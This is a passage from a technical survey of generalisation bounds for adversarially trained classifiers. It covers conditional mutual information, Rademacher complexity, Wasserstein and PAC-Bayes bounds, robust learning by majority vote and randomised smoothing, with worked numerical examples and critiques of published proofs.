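Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* that deterministic training usually produces different weights for each selection of examples. The weights then reveal every selection bit, so CMI is $n\ln2$ and the bound is vacuous. Weights can also contain information that never affects a prediction. Steinke and Zakynthinou give the example of a threshold whose last digits encode the entire training sample.

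One remedy is to measure the information about each selection bit separately, for someone who knows only the pair of candidates that bit chooses between. Suppose an algorithm outputs the mean of 10,000 normally distributed numbers with standard deviation 1. Someone who knows all the pairs can work out every bit from the exact mean, so the ordinary bound is 1.18. Someone who knows only one pair learns almost nothing about its bit, because swapping the two candidates typically moves the mean by about 0.0001, while the other 9,999 numbers make it vary by 0.01. The per-example bound is therefore about 0.007. This remedy would not help in Yueksel's high-dimensional problems, where each loss difference reveals its own bit.

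A second remedy is to measure less of the output. In *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026) order the alternatives from loosest to tightest: predictions on the candidates, losses, loss differences, and losses reduced to two values. They say the last characterises the generalisation gap exactly. Harutyunyan and colleagues used predictions to study a network with three million weights, trained deterministically on 4,000 examples. Its generalisation gap was about 1%, and their bound followed the gap closely. In *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, Hellström and Durisi (2022) combined per-example information with losses and obtained tighter bounds for deep networks in some cases.

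Computing these quantities requires training repeatedly on different selections. In *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization*, Rammal, Achille and colleagues (2022) draw $n+1$ candidates and leave out one, which reduces the number of possible training samples from $2^n$ to $n+1$. They report non-vacuous bounds for large image-classification tasks. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is roughly the square root of half the information about which candidate was left out, so proving a gap below 0.1 requires less than 0.02 nats. Lu and colleagues find that the leave-one-out bound can be looser. Their framework leaves out any number of candidates, includes both constructions as special cases, and approaches ordinary mutual information as that number grows. They also tighten some of the bounds by conditioning on a single candidate.

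*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) improves a different step, where a measure of dependence is converted into a limit on the probability of a large gap, and so gives guarantees for single runs. However, it compares the weights with the sample without conditioning on pairs, so its generalisation bounds exclude algorithms whose weights reproduce continuous training data exactly.

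### Adversarially trained networks

There seems to be no published value of CMI, or of any of these variants, for an adversarially trained network. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) comes closest. It adds noise to the weights during training and states a bound that depends on the mutual information between the noisy weights and the losses on clean and attacked data, but it calls this information almost impossible to estimate directly. *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports measurements showing that adversarially trained networks extract less information from their inputs than ordinary ones. But that is information about the image a network is processing, and a network could extract little of it while its weights still identify the training set.

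Prediction-based measures would be feasible to compute but would require many adversarial training runs. Loss-based measures are harder to compute because they also require the worst-case loss on every candidate. Losses found by a particular attack would give a valid bound on the gap only for that attack.

A measured gap gives a lower bound on the conditional mutual information. The image network that Yin and colleagues cite had an adversarial gap of 0.49. If that is typical of its training procedure, picking the candidate with the lower loss identifies the training example about 74.5% of the time. By Fano's inequality, the loss differences must then contain at least 0.125 nats of information per pair, 18% of the maximum. The worked examples assumed 0.01 nats per pair, less than a tenth of the minimum for this network's weights.

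## Bounds that hold for every classifier in a class

Because CMI depends on the training algorithm, any change to the algorithm would require a new measurement. Uniform bounds don't depend on the algorithm. They apply to a class of classifiers fixed in advance, such as all linear classifiers whose weights have L2 norm at most 5. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training sample, the bound holds simultaneously for every classifier in the class. It therefore covers the classifier from a single training run, and the guarantee is no weaker if someone trains with twenty seeds and keeps their favourite.

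### Fitting random signs

Khim and Loh and Yin and colleagues measure the richness of a class by its Rademacher complexity. Give each training example a random sign $\sigma_i$, then look for the classifier whose losses line up best with the signs:

$$\mathfrak R=\mathbb E_\sigma\,\sup_{w}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell_\varepsilon(w,z_i).$$

A class that can match any pattern of signs can also fit the noise in a sample. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard theorem limits the generalisation gap of every classifier in the class to $2\mathfrak R+3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$. The largest loss under attack is also between 0 and 1, so the theorem applies to it too. The remaining step is to bound $\mathfrak R$ for the adversarial losses.

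For a linear classifier, take the hinge loss and cap it at 1. The capped loss is still 1 for every wrong prediction, and it never changes faster than the margin, so its complexity is at most that of the margins. Under attack the margin is $y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. If the weights have L2 norm at most $c$ and the inputs have length at most $b$, the first part contributes at most $cb/\sqrt n$. The second part multiplies $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ by the mean of the signs. When that mean is positive, the best choice is a weight vector of zero. When it is negative, the best choice is the largest dual norm in the class, $c_*$. The mean sign has typical size $1/\sqrt n$ and is negative half the time, so the attack adds at most $\varepsilon c_*/(2\sqrt n)$. Altogether,

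$$R_\varepsilon(w)\le\hat R_\varepsilon(w)+\frac{2cb+\varepsilon c_*}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Khim and Loh also state this bound for the uncapped hinge loss, but the last term assumes a loss of at most 1.

The earlier worked example had a clean training risk of 0.2, weights of norm 5, an L2 budget of 0.1 and 10,000 examples, so the adversarial training risk is at most 0.7. If inputs have length at most 1, the middle term is 0.105, and for 95% confidence the last term is 0.041, which gives a total of 0.85. The best CMI bound for the same numbers was 0.84, but it held only for the average over training runs and required assuming a CMI of 100 nats. For linear classifiers with modest weights, the uniform bound seems preferable because it holds for the actual run and requires no assumptions about the algorithm.

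### When the number of inputs matters

Under an L∞ attack, $c_*$ is the largest L1 norm in the class. If the class limits only the L2 norm, to 5, then $c_*$ can reach $5\sqrt d$, or 277 for images of 3,072 numbers. At a budget of 8/255 and with 10,000 examples, the attack then adds 0.087 to the gap term. It affects the training loss much more, because a classifier with an L1 norm of 277 has a linear perturbation term of 8.7. The dimension increases the perturbation term $\sqrt n$ times as much as it increases the gap term.

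The factor matters more for a classifier that has a small L1 norm but belongs to a class that allows large ones. Yin and colleagues prove it unavoidable with a lower limit that matches the upper one up to a constant:

$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak R_{\text{clean}},\;\frac{k\,\varepsilon c_*}{\sqrt n}\Big\}\;\le\;\mathfrak R_{\text{adv}}\;\le\;\mathfrak R_{\text{clean}}+\frac{\varepsilon c_*}{\sqrt n},$$

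where both complexities are those of the margins and $k$ is a universal constant. The extra complexity comes entirely from differences in dual norm between classifiers. If every weight vector in the class had the same dual norm, the attack would lower all margins equally, the random signs would average out, and the complexity would be the same with and without an attack.

Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. They found that an L1 penalty reduced the adversarial generalisation error and that the gap was larger when the inputs had more dimensions.

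### Giving each path its own attack

The lowest margin within the budget is intractable to compute for a deep network, so Khim and Loh replace the network with a tree. Each path from the first layer to the output gets its own copy of the input, and the attacker may perturb each copy separately. Finding the worst perturbation on each path is again a linear problem, and the dual norm gives its solution.

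On the cancelling network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, at $x=1$ with a budget of 0.1, the attacker lowers the first copy to 0.9 and raises the second to 1.1. The score drops by 0.2, although no real attack can change it. Interval bound propagation gave the same 0.2. The two calculations agree for any network of this kind because both use the signs of the weights that follow to choose the upper or lower end of each first-layer neuron's range.

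The gap term for the tree grows with the product of the layers' norms. Suppose a network has two hidden layers, the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights sum to at most 10, and the squared weights of the first layer sum to at most 100. With inputs of length at most 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 50,000 examples, the complexity part of the gap term is about 25, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

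Yin and colleagues show that if a class of networks limits only the product of the layers' spectral norms, its complexity under an L∞ attack also grows with the dimension $d$ and is at least a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$. A known clean bound, which also requires limits on other norms of the layers, depends on the dimension only logarithmically. For networks with one hidden layer, they avoid an explicit dependence on the dimension by limiting the L1 norm of the first layer and replacing the true worst-case loss with an upper bound from semidefinite programming.

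### Pricing the attacker's moves

Tu and colleagues bound adversarial risk by clean training risk plus a perturbation term, treating the attack as a change in the data distribution. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one into the other. An attack moves no example by more than $\varepsilon$, so the attacked distribution lies within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. The adversarial risk is therefore at most the largest risk under any distribution within that distance. This also allows for attacks that move some examples farther than $\varepsilon$, as long as the average move is at most $\varepsilon$.

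The worst case over all these distributions has a dual form. For the training sample $\hat P$,

$$\max_{Q\text{ within }\varepsilon\text{ of }\hat P}\mathbb E_Q\,\ell(w,Z)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{z'}\big[\ell(w,z')-\lambda\,d(z_i,z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $d$ is the distance between examples. Think of $\lambda$ as a price that the attacker pays per unit of distance. Any permitted set of moves produces an average loss equal to the loss net of payments plus the payments themselves. The net part is at most the average of the maxima, and the payments are at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, so the right side is an upper bound at every price. The duality theorem adds that the best price makes the two sides equal.

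Let $\lambda^+$ be the smallest penalty rate at which no move from any training example increases the loss by more than the penalty for that move. At this rate, the attacker gains nothing by moving any example, so each maximum equals the clean loss and the worst-case risk is at most $\hat R(w)+\lambda^+\varepsilon$.

For a linear classifier with hinge loss, moving an input by a distance $s$ raises the loss by at most $\|w\|_*s$, so a penalty of $\|w\|_*$ per unit distance offsets the gain from any move. With a smaller penalty, moving an example with a margin of at most 1 can still produce a net increase, if there is room to move it in the direction that reduces its margin fastest. One such example is enough to make $\lambda^+$ equal to the dual norm $\|w\|_*$, and $\lambda^+\varepsilon$ is then the familiar linear term $\|w\|_*\varepsilon$.

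The three examples with margins 0.4, 1.2 and 3.0 show why the bound is loose. With $w=(3,4)$ and an L2 budget of 0.1 per example, the real attacker raises the mean loss from 0.2 to 0.467. The Wasserstein attacker can pool the three budgets and move the first example by 0.3, which adds 1.5 to its loss and 0.5 to the mean. The mean loss is then 0.7, which equals the clean loss plus the linear term. The linear term is therefore exact for an attacker with an average budget, and it overstates the real attacker's damage only because that attacker is limited on each example. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023) show in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk Under Misspecified Models* that, for continuous losses and predictors, this overstatement disappears if the distance between distributions limits the longest move instead of the average one.

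When the inputs are bounded, large margins slightly reduce the maximum loss increase per unit of distance from a training input. If every training input were $0.6$ times the unit vector along $w$, every margin would be 3. Within the unit ball, an input could move at most 1.6 against the weights, and the loss would start to rise only after a move of 0.4. The maximum increase per unit of distance would then be 3.75 instead of 5, and the perturbation term would be 0.375. The actual attack would still not increase the loss.

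Tu and colleagues give a larger limit, the greater of $\|w\|_2$ and the maximum of $2y\,w\cdot x$ over the training examples, because they let the attacker change labels and count each change as a distance of 1. For the three examples this limit is 6. The exact value is still 5, since flipping the third label raises that example's loss only from 0 to 4. If the attacker cannot change labels, the limit is just $\|w\|_2$.

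For new data, their bound is

$$R_\varepsilon(w)\le\hat R(w)+\lambda^+\varepsilon+\frac{24K+12\sqrt\pi\,\Lambda D}{\sqrt n}+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$K$ measures how many classifiers it takes to approximate the whole class at successively finer scales, $D$ is the largest distance between two examples, and $M$ is the largest loss. $\Lambda$ is the width of the range that contains the optimal dual variable for every classifier and sample. It is zero without an attack, and it shrinks once the budget $\varepsilon$ is very large, because the optimal dual variable never exceeds $M/\varepsilon$. In the bounds of Khim and Loh and of Yin and colleagues, the attack's contribution instead keeps growing with the budget.

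The constants in this bound are large. For linear classifiers of norm at most 5 with ten-dimensional inputs and 10,000 examples, the $K$ term alone is 22.8, compared with 0.1 for the corresponding Rademacher term. The clean hinge loss cannot exceed 6 when inputs have length at most 1. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may be loose and suggest that Rademacher complexity might remove its dependence on dimension.

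### The multi-label theorem of 2020

Yang and colleagues built their first multi-label theorem on this argument. The loss is the Euclidean distance between the vector of $m$ labels and the vector of scores. For weight matrices of rank at most $k$ and spectral norm at most $s$, and inputs of length at most $b$, the theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_\varepsilon\le\hat R_\varepsilon+96\sqrt{\frac{k\,bs(1+bs)}{n}}+\frac{12\sqrt\pi\,C_h(m+2b)}{\sqrt n}+(m+bs)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

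where $C_h$ is the larger of the spectral norm and 1. The phone-app data has sixteen labels, and half of its 966 apps, 483, went into training. Set $b=s=C_h=1$. The label vector has length 4 and the score vector has length at most 1, so the clean loss can never exceed 5.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Rank term, $k=16$ | 24.7 |
| Rank term, $k=1$ | 6.2 |
| Term with $C_h$ | 17.4 |
| Confidence term, $\delta=0.05$ | 0.9 |

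The bound is vacuous, and the term with $C_h$ alone is enough to make it so. That term would fall below 5 only with about 5,900 training apps, and below 0.5 only with about 590,000. Part of the term is avoidable, because two vectors of sixteen labels differ by at most 8 in Euclidean distance, not the printed 16. Correcting this would lower the term to 9.7. With fewer than four labels, the printed distance is too small instead. The term also remains when the budget is zero, because the proof replaces $\Lambda$, which would be zero, with $C_h$, which is never below 1.

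Yang and colleagues conclude from the rank term that low-rank classifiers are harder to attack, but their proof counts classifiers as if a matrix of rank $k$ had only $k$ adjustable numbers. With a single label and $d$ inputs, the matrix has rank at most 1 but $d$ adjustable weights. This is why the corresponding term of Tu and colleagues contains $\sqrt d$. The inequality may still be true because its constants are so generous, but the proof doesn't establish it or the role it gives to rank.

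### The worst classifier in the class

With better constants, a uniform bound would still have to cover the classifier with the largest gap, even if no sensible algorithm would choose it. The predictor that memorised noisy labels had an adversarial gap of at least 0.21. If a class contains such a predictor for typical samples, every uniform gap term for the class must be at least 0.21, including when the bound is applied to an algorithm that avoids memorising.

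More and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of the adversarial losses for squared loss and predictors with a common Lipschitz constant $L$. It is at least half the forced gap, minus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$, and at most twice the complexity of the clean losses. The upper bound holds because the worst loss within an L2 ball comes from either the highest or the lowest prediction in the ball, and both are functions of the ball's centre with the same Lipschitz constant as the original predictor. For this very rich class, an attack therefore makes uniform convergence harder by a factor of at most two.

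They use these results to connect adversarial generalisation to the "law of robustness", under which a predictor's training error can fall below the noise level of the labels only if its output changes steeply somewhere. For arbitrary bounded data with $n$ examples and $d$ inputs, $L$ must be at least of order $n^{1/d}$. With 50,000 examples, $n^{1/d}$ is 224 for two inputs but only 1.004 for 3,072, so at image dimensions this version of the law barely depends on sample size.

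More and colleagues then restrict the class to predictors with a small mean squared adversarial loss. The resulting lower limit on $L$ depends on the attack radius, which they describe as a change in the order of the law. The limit levels off as the sample grows. For the memorising predictor, with noise variance 0.25, a clean training risk of 0.01 and an attack radius of 0.1, it approaches 4. The $n^{1/d}$ law still applies to these predictors, so the new limit is the weaker of the two for large samples, and its levelling off does not show that a smooth predictor can fit the noise.

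Choosing a smaller class reduces the gap term but may leave out every good classifier. Liu and colleagues include this approximation error in their analysis of adversarially trained networks, which bounds the excess over the best adversarial risk. For a fixed budget and a best predictor of smoothness $\alpha$, the bound shrinks as $n^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With input dimension $d=10$ and $\alpha=1$, the exponent is $1/23$, so halving the bound takes about eight million times as much data. This is only an upper bound, and reducing the excess risk on real data may take much less.

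### Voting where uniform convergence fails

Some classes have no uniform bound that shrinks as the sample grows. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) starts from a 2019 result by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro. If the attacker may use arbitrary sets of perturbations, there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no algorithm can learn robustly when it must output a classifier from that class. Minimising the adversarial training error fails even though some classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk. A shrinking uniform bound would make this method succeed, so none can exist for that class. Linear classifiers avoid the problem because their VC dimension does not increase under attack, according to a proof by Cullina and colleagues that Yin and colleagues cite.

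A majority vote can be robust even when the individual classifiers are not. Suppose each input has 100 possible perturbations, and each trained classifier is wrong at one of them, chosen at random. An attacker who knows the classifier can always pick that perturbation, so each classifier has an adversarial error rate of 1. But any given perturbation fools only about 1% of the classifiers, so a majority vote over many classifiers is right everywhere. Montasser trains on many random resamples of the data, minimising the adversarial error each time, and outputs the majority vote. For a class of VC dimension $D$ that contains a perfectly robust classifier, the adversarial error of the vote is of order $D/n$. Earlier guarantees required a sample size that could grow exponentially with $D$.

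In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently obtained the same rate with a short counting proof. Their method keeps each training example with probability one half, trains on the examples kept, and takes the vote over all possible subsets. In the proof, they leave out each of the $n$ examples in turn and let $q$ be the number of left-out examples that an attack can make the vote misclassify. For each of these $q$ examples, they fix one perturbation that causes the error.

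At least half of the classifiers trained without such an example are wrong at its perturbation, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce an error there. At least one subset in sixteen therefore produces $q/5$ or more of these errors. A class of VC dimension $D$ allows relatively few patterns of errors, so some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must occur for a sizeable share of the subsets. Each classifier has no adversarial error on the examples it trained on, so it can be wrong at one of these perturbations only if its subset left the example out. A pattern with at least $q/5$ errors can therefore occur for at most a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of the subsets. These lower and upper bounds are compatible only if $q\le60D$.

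The vote's adversarial error on new data is therefore at most about $60D/n$ on average, or 0.06 for $D=10$ and 10,000 examples. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, a version with a learned voting threshold comes within order $\sqrt{D/n}$ of the lowest adversarial risk in the class. Both rates match the best possible rates for clean learning, up to constants. For particular distributions, robust learning can still require more examples than clean learning. Yin and colleagues cite a problem with two well-separated Gaussian classes that takes a fixed number of examples to learn on clean data but a number of order $\sqrt d$ under attack.

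These theorems bound the error of one voting rule, not of every classifier in the class, and they contain no perturbation term. The unavoidable damage from an attack is instead included in the lowest adversarial risk, which is unknown in advance. The theorems also assume that each training run minimizes the adversarial error exactly, whereas adversarial training of networks only approximates the minimum. Montasser proves that for some classes of VC dimension $D$, any method that makes fewer than $2^{D+1}-1$ such exact training runs can fail, however many examples it has.

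## PAC-Bayes bounds for randomly drawn weights

A uniform bound has to allow for the worst classifier in a class, whichever one training produces. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead depends on the weights that training produces. It uses a probability distribution over weights, chosen before looking at the data, and is smaller when training produces weights that are likely under that distribution.

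### The price of leaving the prior

The distribution chosen in advance is the prior, $Q_0$. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior $Q$, and the learned weights are a random draw from it. The posterior need not follow from Bayes' rule. It is often a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far training has moved:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_0)=\mathbb E_{W\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(W)}{Q_0(W)}.$$

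If the prior is spread evenly over 1,000 classifiers and the posterior picks one of them, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats.

For losses between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training sample, for every posterior at once:

$$\mathbb E_{W\sim Q}R_\varepsilon(W)\le\mathbb E_{W\sim Q}\hat R_\varepsilon(W)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_0)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

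Like the CMI and Rademacher bounds, this bound applies to the loss under attack without a new proof. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, state a closely related bound for adversarial loss. The first term on the right is again the clean training risk plus the mean added loss, now averaged over the posterior.

Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 weights with an L2 norm of 5 and is trained on 10,000 examples. The prior and posterior are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate, with the prior centred at zero and the posterior at the trained weights. The divergence is $5^2/(2\times0.1^2)=1{,}250$ nats, and the last term is 0.25 at 95% confidence. A standard deviation of 1 would cut the divergence to 12.5 nats and the term to 0.03. But the noisy weights would have a norm of about 100, so an L2 attack with a budget of 0.1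 could lower the margin by 10, compared with 0.5 for the trained weights without noise.

A prior centred closer to the final weights avoids this conflict. If a prior learned from separate data is centred 0.5 away from the final weights, the divergence is 12.5 nats even with the smaller noise.

CMI is an average of divergences of the same kind, with a prior that may depend on the candidate pairs but not on the selection bits. The CMI bound holds on average over training samples, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound holds for the given sample with probability at least $1-\delta$ over its draw. The PAC-Bayes KL term can also be calculated after one training run, but its average over samples is at least as large as the CMI. For a deterministic algorithm with a continuous prior, the KL term is infinite, while CMI is always at most $n\ln2$.

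The bound still limits only the average error over the posterior, so it guarantees little about a single draw of the weights. It guarantees more about a majority vote over the posterior. An attack that fools the vote must fool weight settings that hold at least half of the posterior probability, so the vote's adversarial error rate is at most twice the posterior average.

### Sampled perturbations and a real attacker

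*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) studies such majority votes but replaces the worst perturbation with random ones. Its averaged adversarial risk is the probability that one perturbation, drawn from a chosen distribution, makes the vote wrong. Its averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of $k$ drawn perturbations does.

Neither the averaged risk nor the averaged-max risk can exceed the true adversarial risk if all the draws respect the budget. Suppose every input has a harmful region that a random perturbation hits 1% of the time. The averaged risk is 0.01 and the averaged-max risk with 100 draws is 0.63, but an attacker who searches for the region succeeds every time. An upper bound on either quantity therefore doesn't bound the true adversarial risk.

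Viallard and colleagues show that the true adversarial risk is at most the averaged risk plus the total variation distance between randomly perturbed examples and worst-case ones. This distance can be as large as 1, and Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* that it is very hard to estimate.

The experiments used votes of decision trees, which in one task distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s under an L2 perturbation budget of 1. Viallard and colleagues used about 7,000 images to learn the trees and the prior, and another 5,000 to learn the posterior and compute the bound. To sample perturbations, they attacked the prior's vote with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes many small steps, and then added 100 different draws of slight noise. The table gives test risks and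 bounds for trees that output only a sign.

| Training images | Averaged risk | Bound | Averaged-max risk | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 26.3% | 57.7% | 32.5% | 80.1% |
| With uniform noise | 15.1% | 35.5% | 19.0% | 53.1% |
| Attacked | 2.1% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 14.3% |

All of these bounds are informative about the risks they cover. However, the 100 perturbations of an image are all close to a single point, and the attack that found this point targeted the prior's vote rather than the final vote. Averaged-max risk is therefore only slightly higher than averaged risk here, and a more varied set of attacks might have raised it much more.

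### From noisy weights to one network

PAC-Bayes can also produce a guarantee for a single network with no noise in its weights. A network's margin on an input is the score of the true class minus the highest other score, and its robust margin is the lowest margin that any perturbation within the budget can produce. The proof uses Gaussian noise small enough that, at least half the time, it changes every robust margin by less than $\gamma/2$. If an attack fools the original network on an input, these noisy versions have robust margins of at most $\gamma/2$ on that input. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds how often they have such margins on new data by how often they do on training data. Whenever one of them has such a margin on a training input, the original network's robust margin on that input is at most $\gamma$.

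The noise does not appear in the final result, but its size determines the KL term. If small changes to a network's weights change its outputs a lot, only a little noise can be added to the weights, so the KL divergence from the prior is large.

PAC-Bayes bounds are harder to prove under attack because changing the weights also changes which perturbation the attacker chooses. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, bounded the risk under three specific gradient-based attacks. For the one-step attack, they assumed that the gradient of the loss has norm at least $\kappa$ at every input the attacker can reach, so that a small change in the weights could not turn the attack in a completely different direction. This assumption is hard to reconcile with successful training, because a smooth loss is nearly flat around confident, correct predictions.

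The assumption is also expensive. In the version that Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, restate, it multiplies the main part of the bound by

$$1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{D}\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{D}\prod_{j\le i}\|W_j\|_2 .$$

This factor is 101 for ten layers of spectral norm 1, a budget of 0.1 and $\kappa=0.01$, and it grows without bound as $\kappa$ shrinks to zero.

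Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, removed the assumption by comparing the robust margins directly. If two functions differ by at most $t$ at every point, their lowest values differ by at most $t$, even if they reach them at different points. It doesn't matter how far the best attack moves. Inputs of length at most $B$ have length at most $B+\varepsilon$ after an L2 attack, so for a ReLU network with $D$ layers of width at most $h$, the gap is at most of order

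$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2D^2h\ln(Dh)\,\Phi+\ln(Dn/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}},\qquad \Phi=(s_1s_2\cdots s_D)^2\Big(\frac{F_1^2}{s_1^2}+\dots+\frac{F_D^2}{s_D^2}\Big).$$

Here $s_i$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$'s weight matrix, and $F_i$ is its Frobenius norm. When the perturbation budget is zero, the bound reduces to Neyshabur and colleagues' earlier bound for clean data.

The training term still requires the worst case over perturbations. One can use clean training data instead by counting the examples whose clean margin is at most $\gamma+\sqrt2\,\varepsilon L$, where $L$ is the network's L2 Lipschitz constant. This accounts for the attack by raising the margin required of each training example rather than by adding a separate loss term.

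For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 makes the main part of the gap bound only about 3% larger through the factor $B+\varepsilon$. The measured gaps grow much more than that. Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-19 image networks with and without attacks:

| Dataset | Clean gap | Clean bound | Adversarial gap | Adversarial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | $1.33\times10^4$ | 9.67% | $3.23\times10^4$ |
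| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | $1.34\times10^9$ | 51.41% | $5.97\times10^{10}$ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | $3.41\times10^{11}$ | 78.82% | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

Xiao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training enlarges the gap by producing weights with a larger $\Phi$. The bounds do rise in every row, but all six are vacuous, and they don't reliably indicate the size of a gap. The adversarial gap on MNIST and the clean gap on CIFAR-10 are nearly equal, yet their bounds differ by a factor of about 40,000.

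These results hold for all weights at once, so Viallard and colleagues class the bound of Farnia and colleagues as a uniform bound, even though its proof uses PAC-Bayes.

### Certificates below 1

Mustafa and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds by keeping the noise in the weights and adding noise to the inputs as well. The input noise is used for randomised smoothing, in which the classifier predicts the class that a network outputs most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image. If the network outputs that class with probability $p>\tfrac12$, no L2 perturbation shorter than the noise's standard deviation times the normal quantile of $p$ can change the prediction. For a standard deviation of 0.5 and $p=0.9$, this distance is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$.

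A training image counts as an error if the smoothed prediction is wrong or this distance is less than the budget. The resulting error rate is an upper bound on the adversarial training error for any attack within the budget, and it is practical to estimate by sampling the noise.

Mustafa and colleagues prove that Gaussian noise in the weights of a linear classifier raises its average hinge-type loss under attack, as the norm calculation above suggests. The smoothing compensates for this effect of random weights by limiting how sensitive the predictions can be to the input, regardless of the weights.

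To reach new data, they use a sharper form of the PAC-Bayes bound. For a training error $q$, it gives the largest $p$ that satisfies

$$q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_0)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 50,000 examples, a divergence of 500 nats and 95% confidence, a training error of 0.3 gives a bound of 0.368, compared with 0.371 from the square-root form. For a training error of zero, the bounds are 0.010 and 0.071, respectively.

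The experiments covered a network with about 4.8 million weights on MNIST and one with about 41 million on CIFAR-10, over a range of L2 budgets. The plotted bounds were below 1 on both datasets and barely exceeded the certified error on held-out images. Training on attacked images improved the certificates without noticeably widening the gap.

A learned prior was essential on CIFAR-10, where networks with a prior chosen without data did no better than guessing. Training and certification on this dataset took about 30 hours with eight A100 GPUs.

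The printed theorem for the computed certificate needs a correction. The procedure can't average over every possible draw of the weights, so it averages over a finite number and adds an allowance for sampling error. In the theorem, this allowance shrinks as the number of training images grows, but it should shrink as the number of draws grows. If half of the posterior's weights were wrong on every image and half on none, the average error would be one half, but an estimate from a single draw would be zero half the time, however many images there were. The plotted certificates are valid only if the calculation used a large enough allowance.

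Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, seek guarantees on clean data for ordinary networks without noise. They report non-vacuous bounds for 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million weights, including a bound of 0.3 for one with a validation error of 0.2. Their bound is the training error plus a term that depends on how the sample is spread over regions of the input space, but not on the network.

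This cannot work for every network trained on that sample. A network that memorises its training images and is wrong everywhere else has a training error of 0 and a population error of 1, yet its bound would be below 0.3 too. The theorem requires data that was not used in training.

### Perturbing the weights instead of the inputs

In all the bounds on true adversarial risk above, the weights vary at random and the attacker then chooses the worst input. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, also choose the worst change to the weights. The two quantities are

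$$\mathbb E_u\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\varepsilon(w+u,z_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{\|v\|\le\rho\|w\|}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\varepsilon(w+v,z_i),$$

where $u$ is random noise and $\rho$ limits the relative size of the change $v$ (in practice layer by layer). No attacker makes this change. It is a training device for finding weights around which the adversarial loss stays low.

A change to the weights applies to all the examples at once, just as a perturbation of an input applies to all its labels. Take $w=(3,4)$ and two examples whose inputs, multiplied by their labels, are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. An L2 attack with a budget of 0.1 on each input lowers both margins by 0.5. A weight change of length 0.5, which is 10% of the norm of $w$, could lower either margin by 0.5 but can lower both by only 0.35.

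On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the method raised a network's accuracy on attacked test images from 44.4% to 54.7% at the end of training. Much of this gain came from preventing a late decline, since the best accuracy at any point in training rose only from 52.8% to 55.4%. With a larger network and the stronger AutoAttack, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 54.0%.

Wu and colleagues justify the method with a PAC-Bayes bound that contains the average loss under Gaussian weight noise. They replace this average with the worst-case loss in a small ball around the weights, on the grounds that an average never exceeds a maximum. But Gaussian noise can move the weights outside that ball.

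Shrinking the noise to fit the ball makes the KL term very large. For ten million weights and $\rho=0.005$, noise whose typical length equals the ball's radius gives a KL divergence of $2\times10^{11}$ nats with a prior centred at zero. With 50,000 images, the bound's complexity term would be about 8,000. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the method than the bound.

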